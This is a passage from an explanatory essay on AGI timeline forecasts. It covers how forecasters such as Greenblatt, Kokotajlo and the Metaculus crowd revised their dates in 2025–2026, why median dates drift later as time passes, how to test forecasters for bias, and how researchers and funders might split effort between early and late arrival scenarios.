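which is the spring of 2028. But nobody knows the present uplift well. He treats 1.04, from a METR study, as something like a lower bound, and with that figure the same formula gives the spring of 2030.

All three methods gave similar dates, which made him somewhat more confident. The group admits that its members may have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views, though they tried to choose them before looking at the results. The August forecasts also leave out delays imposed by governments, so for any member who had previously allowed for such delays, part of the change since April comes from leaving them out.

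### Greenblatt's reversal

In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt forecast when AI would be able to fully automate AI research and development, a milestone he expects somewhat before AGI in the demanding sense. At the start of 2025 he gave this a 25% chance of happening by the start of 2029 and a 50% chance by the start of 2033. By August he had lowered these chances to 15% and 45%.

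The passage of time without AGI explains very little of the first drop. For that alone to lower his forecast from 25% to 15%, he would have needed to put about 12 of his 25 percentage points on the first seven or eight months of 2025, which makes no sense for someone whose median was eight years away. He changed his mind because progress had been fast but not extremely fast. He had thought that a large expansion of reinforcement learning might bring METR's time horizon to eight hours by then. Instead, the time horizon had been doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with every 185 days in 2024, without any very large jump.

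The probability he took from the years before 2029 was split evenly between 2029–2032, which rose from 25% to 30%, and later dates or never, which rose from 50% to 55%. His estimate for 2029–2032 barely changed if the research isn't automated by 2029: the chance that it happens in those four years was 33% on his old forecast and 35% on his new one. Events in 2025 had made him more willing to extrapolate a fast trend, which was a reason to raise the 2033 figure, but he thought the absence of a leap outweighed it.

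Eight months later, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) nearly doubled the probability for the end of 2028, to a bit below 30%. Part of that rise comes from a change of milestone. The new figure is for the point at which a company would be better off losing all its human researchers than going back to the AI of 2020. For full automation, the milestone Greenblatt had used before, his figure was about 26%, almost exactly his starting figure from fifteen months earlier.

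Several models had beaten his expectations by then. He had also watched AI systems do months of work on large software projects where the AI could easily test its own results. He had expected the time horizon on such projects to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but it looked more like twenty times. But he also saw that the models still showed poor judgment on less well-specified tasks, and that this was improving more slowly.

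Greenblatt had changed his median date for full automation to one about two years sooner. A commenter on a LessWrong copy of the AI Futures Project's April update tried to reproduce the change from METR's trend alone. By the commenter's calculation, AI would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability in February 2029, only about six months sooner than Greenblatt had projected in August. Greenblatt answered that he also expected faster progress, more help from AI in research, and the doublings to start speeding up sooner. Most of his revision therefore came from expectations that the measured trend doesn't confirm or rule out.

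Some of the dates moved because forecasters' views were unstable. Greenblatt first wrote in that discussion that his median was early 2031, then thought harder and corrected it to somewhat later. He says his views had changed moderately within a week. A revision of a few months by such a forecaster may not reflect any news.

Others also moved their dates earlier in 2026. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, admitted that he had finished a video on why everyone's dates were getting later just as they began to get earlier. By July his own date had moved about a year earlier. His reasons included useful AI agents, which arrived about a year before he might have guessed, and AI companies' revenue, which grew faster than almost anyone expected. The time horizon kept doubling every four months, which is probably the best-known evidence of rapid progress, but this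 did not change his forecast because he had already expected it. AI's poor performance at messy work such as running a shop pushed his date slightly later.

### Metaculus in 2025 and 2026

The median forecast on Metaculus' AGI question was July 2032 in August 2025. By February 2026 it had moved to July 2033, according to *Futures of Intelligence* (2026).

That one-year slip may be little more than the effect of waiting. The August 2025 forecast assigned AGI an average of about 11 percentage points of probability a year until late 2027, and 2.7 a year after its median. Half a year without AGI would eliminate 5.5 points and move the median later by half that amount, 2.75 points, which corresponds to almost exactly one year at the later rate. The calculation is rougher than this close match suggests, because the probability was surely not spread so evenly.

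By late July 2026, the median date in Metaculus' own list of questions was October 2032, three months later than in August 2025. On the same rough assumptions, a year without AGI should by itself have moved the median to about the middle of 2034, so the crowd had become more optimistic about early AGI. New evidence may not explain all of the change, since the July forecasters were not exactly the same group as the year before.

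### "Always the same number of years away"

The median AGI forecast on Metaculus was about fifty years away in 2020, as TechBullion reports, and about seven years away by 2026. Kokotajlo's median stayed between two and a half and five years away from December 2022 to April 2026. The common complaint that the forecast date recedes as fast as one approaches it therefore describes Metaculus poorly but fits Kokotajlo better.

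To judge whether that is a fault, one has to separate two quantities. One is the probability of AGI by a fixed date, such as January 2033. A forecaster shouldn't be able to predict which way this will move, because today's probability is already the average of the probabilities she may hold later:

P(AGI by the date) = sum over possible evidence of P(evidence) × P(AGI by the date, given that evidence)

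If she expected her future figure to be lower on average, she should lower today's figure until the two agree.

The average of a forecaster's possible later probabilities has to include the futures in which AGI has arrived. Kokotajlo's January 2026 forecast gives a 63% chance of AGI by January 2033, including a 28% chance that it arrives before January 2029. If it does arrive before then, the 63% becomes 100%. If it doesn't, which has a 72% chance, waiting alone lowers the 63% to 35/72, or 49%. The average is 0.28 × 100% + 0.72 × 49%, which equals the original 63%. His probability should therefore fall if AGI hasn't arrived by January 2029, and that fall would not be a sign of a mistake.

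The other quantity is the median date. As an earlier section showed, it moves later in those same futures just because time passes, unless there is encouraging news. Nobody issues a new median in the futures where AGI has arrived, so people who compare old forecasts with new ones are always in a world without AGI, where even perfect forecasters tend to move their dates later. Someone in a LessWrong discussion, *Has anyone increased their AGI timelines?*, made nearly the same point, observing that most people who had predicted AGI before 2022 must have moved their dates since.

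Another participant in that discussion expected in 2015 that AGI would arrive in about 2025, and his more recent median was around 2030. Extrapolating from this shift, he calculated that he should expect his median to be 2032.5 in 2029 and 2033.75 in 2032. Each step is half the one before, so the series approaches 2035. If he were certain to end up at 2035 whatever happened, he should adopt that median at once, because he would already know where his estimate was going. But if he meant only the futures in which AGI still hasn't arrived, he could keep his median of 2030 and expect to move it later in those futures.

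A forecaster can predict the same wait for decades and still be right. In the memoryless example with a 10% chance each year, she has a 12% chance of repeating "6.6 years" for twenty years and a 1.5% chance of repeating it for forty. So the complaint gains force with time, at a rate that depends on the probabilities the forecaster gave at the beginning. Kokotajlo's January 2026 forecast implies a 72% chance of reaching January 2029 without AGI and a 37% chance of reaching January 2033 without it. Neither outcome would count much against his forecast, but reaching 2029 without AGI would if he had given it a 95% chance of arriving by then.

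### What would show bias

A run of slipping medians is weaker evidence against a forecaster than it looks, because AGI can arrive only once. If it arrives in 2035, Kokotajlo's medians of 2027, 2028, 2029 and 2030 will all have been too early, but those four errors won't be independent.

A proper test needs many forecasts of different events, recorded in advance and compared with what happened. About one in five of the events a forecaster gave a 20% chance should have occurred. If only one in twenty did in a large sample, her early probabilities are too high. Most of these events would have to be milestones short of AGI, and someone who predicts benchmark scores well could still misjudge how far those scores are from AGI.

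One can also test whether a forecaster's probabilities swing too much. Suppose she gives an event a probability p and revises it until the outcome is known. If her revisions are unpredictable, as they should be, they are uncorrelated, and their expected squares add up to the variance of the final answer, which is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise:

expected sum of squared revisions = p × (1 − p)

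Greenblatt started at 25% for full automation by 2029, so he should expect the squares of his changes to total 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.19. His fall to 15% and rise to 26% contribute 0.10² + 0.11², or 0.022. That is about 12% of the expected total in roughly a third of the time. One forecast can't establish much, but the reversal between 2025 and 2026 is well within what a careful forecaster should expect, even if it looked erratic. If many forecasts by the same person moved far more than the formula predicts, that person would probably be overreacting to each new model.

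The record for AI so far is mostly individual cases, several of them reported by the forecasters themselves, with errors in both directions. In 2021 Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, which described the following five years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* judges it remarkably accurate but lists some misses. AI first beat people at the board game Diplomacy in late 2022, when he had expected it in 2025, and the United States restricted chip exports more than a year before his date. The rise in AI-generated propaganda he predicted did not happen. Lifland wrote in July 2022 that he and the forecasting crowd had "badly underestimated" progress on two benchmarks, one of mathematics problems and one of general knowledge.

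Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who works for the US government, wrote in March 2026 that the world was around the 90th percentile of his 2021 timelines, according to Wiblin. He seems to mean that he had given only about a 10% chance to progress this fast or faster. It is unremarkable for one forecaster to see an outcome he thought that unlikely, but this is not a case of the expected date moving later.

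*AI 2027* erred the other way, by predicting faster progress than has occurred. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's speed. Its April estimate was about 65%, but the two aren't directly comparable because the project had since dropped some older predictions and changed how it measured others. The project also says the scenario wrongly predicted that China would have merged its AI projects by mid-2026.

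Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 when the scenario came out in April 2025, so a slower pace than the scenario's is roughly what he should have expected. The middle of 2027 was then a little over two years away and the middle of 2028 a little over three, so his median implied about 70% of the scenario's speed. Readers who took the scenario as his central forecast could reasonably call it too fast, but the observed pace doesn't show that his probabilities were biased.

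Early 2027 will bring a more direct test, because Anthropic predicted that what it calls powerful AI would arrive by then. Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, put the chance at about 6%. He gave the company some credit for making the prediction, but wished that it had defined it more precisely and added intermediate ones. Suppose, purely for illustration, that Anthropic had meant 60%. Someone comparing the two forecasters should then shift the odds towards Greenblatt by a factor of a little over two (94/40) if powerful AI doesn't arrive in time, and towards Anthropic by a factor of ten (60/6) if it does.

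## Planning when the likely dates fall into separate periods

People who plan around AGI often work back from a single date, usually the median. When a forecast has two peaks, the median can be a bad choice. In the earlier example of averaging two forecasts, it fell in 2037, midway between the peaks, when AGI was very unlikely to arrive. Someone who aims to be ready by 2037 will be too late half the time, and the rest of the time will usually be about eight years early.

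The median can also be unstable. In the forecast that divided AGI's arrival between 2027–2031 and 2040–2059, lowering the weight on the early period from 51% to 49% moves the median from November 2031 to May 2040, and nobody can judge such weights to within two percentage points.

Even with an ordinary forecast, planning around the median can give the wrong answer. In a post from the newsletter Multiplier, the forum user tlevin considers whether someone who wants to influence AI policy should spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree. The degree would make each year of work from 2029 through 2036 40% more effective. If AGI were certain to arrive at the median date, the end of 2033, the two options would tie, because five years of work at 1.4 times the effect equals seven years of ordinary work. Using the whole distribution gives the degree a slight advantage.

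The post then replaces the date of AGI with the dates of the most important decisions about AI, since many of these will come before or after AGI arrives. Greenblatt endorsed a rough breakdown that puts 15% of the importance before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. The student would miss the first 15 points but gain 18 by adding 40% to the next 45, so the degree is still the better choice.

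The last step weights each period by how much difference one person's work makes in it. The post weights work before 2029 three times as heavily as work in 2029–2036, and work after 2036 a third as heavily. The four shares become 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%, and the degree comes out clearly worse. The multipliers are adapted from answers to a somewhat different survey question, and tlevin says they may be totally wrong. But the degree comes out worse whenever early work counts for more than 1.2 times as much as later work (18/15), so the conclusion holds even if the multiplier is well below three.

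### Probability times leverage

In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor use "leverage" to mean the good that a strategy can be expected to do if a given scenario comes true. A planner multiplies this leverage by the scenario's probability.

Suppose the director of a research institute gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving in 2027–2031 and a 70% chance of arriving in 2040–2059. She thinks work on the early period would do four times as much good if AGI arrives then as work on the late period would do if AGI arrives late, because fewer other people would be working on the early period. The expected value of work on the early period is then 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, compared with 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for the late period.

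If the hundredth person on a problem were as useful as the first, all 100 should work on the early period. More realistically, returns diminish. If each doubling of the staff on a period adds the same benefit, the value of one more person is proportional to the product divided by the number already there. At the best split, moving someone from one period to the other gains nothing, so

1.2 / early staff = 0.7 / late staff

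This puts 63 people on the early period, although AGI is more than twice as likely to come in the late one. The table shows how the split changes with her assumptions.

| Assumption | Staff on the early period |
|---|---|
| As above | 63 |
| Early work is twice as valuable as late work, instead of four times | 46 |
| The early period has a 15% chance, instead of 30% | 41 |
| Late work becomes twice as valuable, because people trained now will train others | 46 |
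| A quarter of the value of early work carries over if AGI comes late | 84 |
| A quarter carries over, but early work is only twice as valuable | 62 |

Suppose AGI has a 30% chance of arriving in the early period and a 70% chance of arriving in the late one, and that work aimed at each period is useful only if AGI arrives then. Most of the staff should switch to the late period once early work would be less than about 2.3 times (70/30) as valuable as late work. Years without AGI can also justify the switch, because they lower the chance of early arrival. If the 30% is spread evenly over the five early years, three years without AGI lower it to about 15%.

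The share of early work's value that carries over to a late arrival matters as much as the leverage. If that share is more than about 37%, everyone should work on the early period, because their work also prepares for a late arrival.

### Hedging early, building for later

Ord's essay for Forethought recommends preparing for both. He thinks governments, universities and civil society do far too little about early arrival, and criticises two ways officials might use an uncertain forecast as an excuse. One is to choose whichever credible date is most convenient. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. The other is to wait until the uncertainty clears, which will probably happen only when it is too late for anything but crude emergency measures.

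He suspects that people who already work on AI risk have the opposite problem and put too little into projects that take five years or more, such as founding a research field, writing a book or training students. Some of these projects grow by themselves. In 2009, he and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 people have since joined.

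Ord estimates that a new book takes about five years to have a real effect. He gives a one in five chance that AI will transform the world before then, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it is still the best about half the time after allowing for AI.

Ord acknowledges that leverage raises how valuable the book must be to justify writing it. Suppose the alternative is quick work worth one unit whenever AI arrives. The book then has to be worth more than 1.25 units if it comes out in time. If quick work is worth three units when AI arrives within five years, its expected value rises to 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4, and the book has to be worth more than 1.75. A very good book could still be worth that much, since a person's best option is often several times better than the next.

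When a forecast has two peaks, extending a long project may not lower its chance of finishing before AGI. In the 60/40 forecast, a two-year project starting in January 2027 has a 76% chance of finishing before AGI. A five-year project and a thirteen-year project each have a 40% chance, because the forecaster gives no probability to the years between the peaks. If she believes that forecast, a project that can't finish before about 2030 may as well take until 2039 to be done properly. The extra years would carry some risk if the gap had some probability, as most of the arguments about breakthroughs suggest it does.

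Long projects also have to suit conditions that differ from today's. If AI transforms the world in 2035, the United States will be in the presidential term after next, and today's leading companies may have collapsed. China will have had 13 years to build its own chip industry in response to American export controls. Ord therefore advises people planning for late arrival to rely less on current politics and to avoid claims that would discredit them if it happens.

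### Whether early arrival offers more leverage

Greenblatt replied on the Effective Altruism Forum that he agreed with many of Ord's points but thought most people should still focus on early arrival. Besides neglect, he gave three reasons to expect work on early arrival to have more leverage. Less will have changed by then, so people can aim their work more precisely. The risks are higher, and most measures against them achieve more when the risks are high. And people may think more clearly about something close and concrete. He also considered early arrival quite likely, giving full automation of AI research about a 25% chance within two and a half years and 50% within five.

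He added that work aimed at early arrival usually remains useful if AI comes late and seldom does much harm, while work aimed at late arrival tends to be less useful if AI comes early. This is plausible for some research, such as methods for monitoring AI systems, but less so for actions that can't be undone. One commenter objected that AI companies justify advancing the technology by saying that powerful AI is coming soon anyway and that careful developers should lead. If AGI would otherwise have come late, that strategy does harm by bringing it closer.

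MacAskill and Taylor dispute that early-arrival scenarios generally offer more leverage. They compare full automation of AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045, leaving aside how likely each date is. They accept that early scenarios are more neglected and carry more risk of AI taking over. But later scenarios give people time to raise money, train researchers and understand the problem better.

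They also argue that preventing a takeover is worth more if the future that follows would be good. They estimated that future's value by multiplying their probabilities of avoiding extreme concentration of power, other catastrophes, bad values among those in charge, and failures of collective judgment. Taylor's estimates make the future worth 29% more if automation comes in 2035 than in 2027, and MacAskill's make it worth 54% more. Lowering the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore do as much good as lowering it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario.

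MacAskill and Taylor think that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately probably meet that condition. Funders probably don't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two, so they should aim closer to 2035. People trying to improve the world that follows a successful transition should aim later still, around 2045.

They have little confidence in the numbers and write that the same exercise on a different day could easily have put the earliest scenario ahead. Their main point is that the calculation has to include the value of the future. Greenblatt's reply is partly compatible with this, because the objection he found most persuasive was that improving the future may deserve much of the effort and may have more leverage if AI comes late, though he tentatively rejected both claims.

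A forecaster with two peaks and almost no probability on 2035 can't simply follow the advice to aim for that year. High leverage in 2035 matters little if AGI is very unlikely to arrive then, so she has to compare the leverage at her two peaks.

The best dates to plan for also depend on a person's job or career stage. In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney suggests that staff at leading AI companies and in key government posts should concentrate on very early arrival, and secondary school students on later dates, even if they all hold the same forecast. A student can do little by 2028 but may be in a good position to help by 2040.

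In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023), Benson-Tilsen argued for more work that would help if AGI came in 20 or 50 years, alongside work for the next 10. His advice follows from his forecast, which gives the first 10 to 15 years far less probability than the 45 or so after them. Work aimed at the first period would have to be between 4 and 15 times as valuable as work aimed at the second to deserve equal effort. Under Greenblatt's probabilities, it would not need that extra value.

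### The 2028 proposal

In 2025, Michael Smith suggested in *Consider chilling out in 2028* that people worried about AI should pause and seriously reconsider their focus on doom if 2028 arrives and the situation "feels basically like it does today". Smith, who writes as Valentine, co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, a group that teaches reasoning skills. He suspected that some of the focus on doom came from emotional distress and that repeated alarms were wearing people out.

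The main objection in the comments was that few forecasters had expected AGI by 2028. One commenter wrote that most people he knew with fairly early dates considered 2032–2037 the most likely period, and that the proposed test made no sense for about 80% of recorded predictions. Even Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026 gives at least a 73% chance that 2028 begins without AGI, so that outcome would hardly count against him. Smith conceded that he hadn't engaged with people's actual forecasts.

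His proposal did set a condition besides the absence of AGI, but "feels basically like it does today" is too vague to test. He admitted he couldn't define it precisely and asked readers for suggestions. If AI had stopped improving between 2025 and 2028, that would be real evidence for later dates. But as another commenter pointed out, a quiet 2028 would be weak evidence about how safe superintelligence will be when it comes.

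Smith was right, though, that people should decide in advance what would change their minds, and he pressed his critics to say what they could observe by 2028. One commenter proposed 2032 or 2034 instead, by which time the expected slowdown in compute should have begun. Another described an earlier sign, whether companies had committed by 2027–2028 to building five-gigawatt training systems.

### Setting a review date

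A review date is useful if some possible result at that date would change the plan. For the institute's director, the passage of time without AGI would by itself lower the best number of staff on the early period from 63 to 58 by January 2028, 51 by January 2029 and 41 by January 2030. A review in 2028 would make little difference unless she also had other evidence, so she chooses January 2030.

In January 2027 she writes down her chance of AGI in each year, assuming it hasn't arrived earlier: 6% for 2027, 6.4% for 2028, 6.8% for 2029 and 7.3% for 2030. She then picks an observation that is more likely under one of her two scenarios than the other, such as an AI system completing a month-long research project without help, and names the people who will judge whether it has happened. Assuming no AGI by January 2030, she gives the observation an 80% chance under the early scenario and a 20%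 chance under the late one. She can then use the odds rule for mixtures to calculate, before she knows the result, how she would revise her probabilities in either case.

| Result in January 2030 | Chance of the early scenario | Chance of AGI in 2030 | Staff on the early period |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI hasn't arrived, milestone not yet checked | 15% | 7% | 41 |
| AGI hasn't arrived, milestone reached | 41% | 20% | 73 |
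| AGI hasn't arrived, milestone missed | 4% | 2% | 15 |

If AGI hasn't arrived, she gives a 29% chance that the milestone has been reached. She can check that her numbers are consistent by weighting 41% and 4% by 29% and 71%, which gives the 15% in the first row.

Which observation she chooses matters more than how exactly she defines it. In his April 2026 post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt predicted that by the end of the year AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person years or even decades, if the results are easy and inexpensive to check. The prediction is clear enough to score, but someone who thinks present methods will stall on less well-defined work could also expect it to come true. In that case, seeing it come true would barely change the odds between the two scenarios.

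A milestone can also come too late to serve as a useful warning. In an interview with Patel, Greenblatt put full automation of AI research at around 2030 or 2031 and AI that beats all humans on the job at a median of 2033. But he said that once he saw automated research, he would probably expect the later milestone within a year. Someone who waits for automated research before preparing for the later milestone should therefore plan on having about one year, not the two or three between the two dates. If preparing takes longer, they need an earlier signal or have to start without one.
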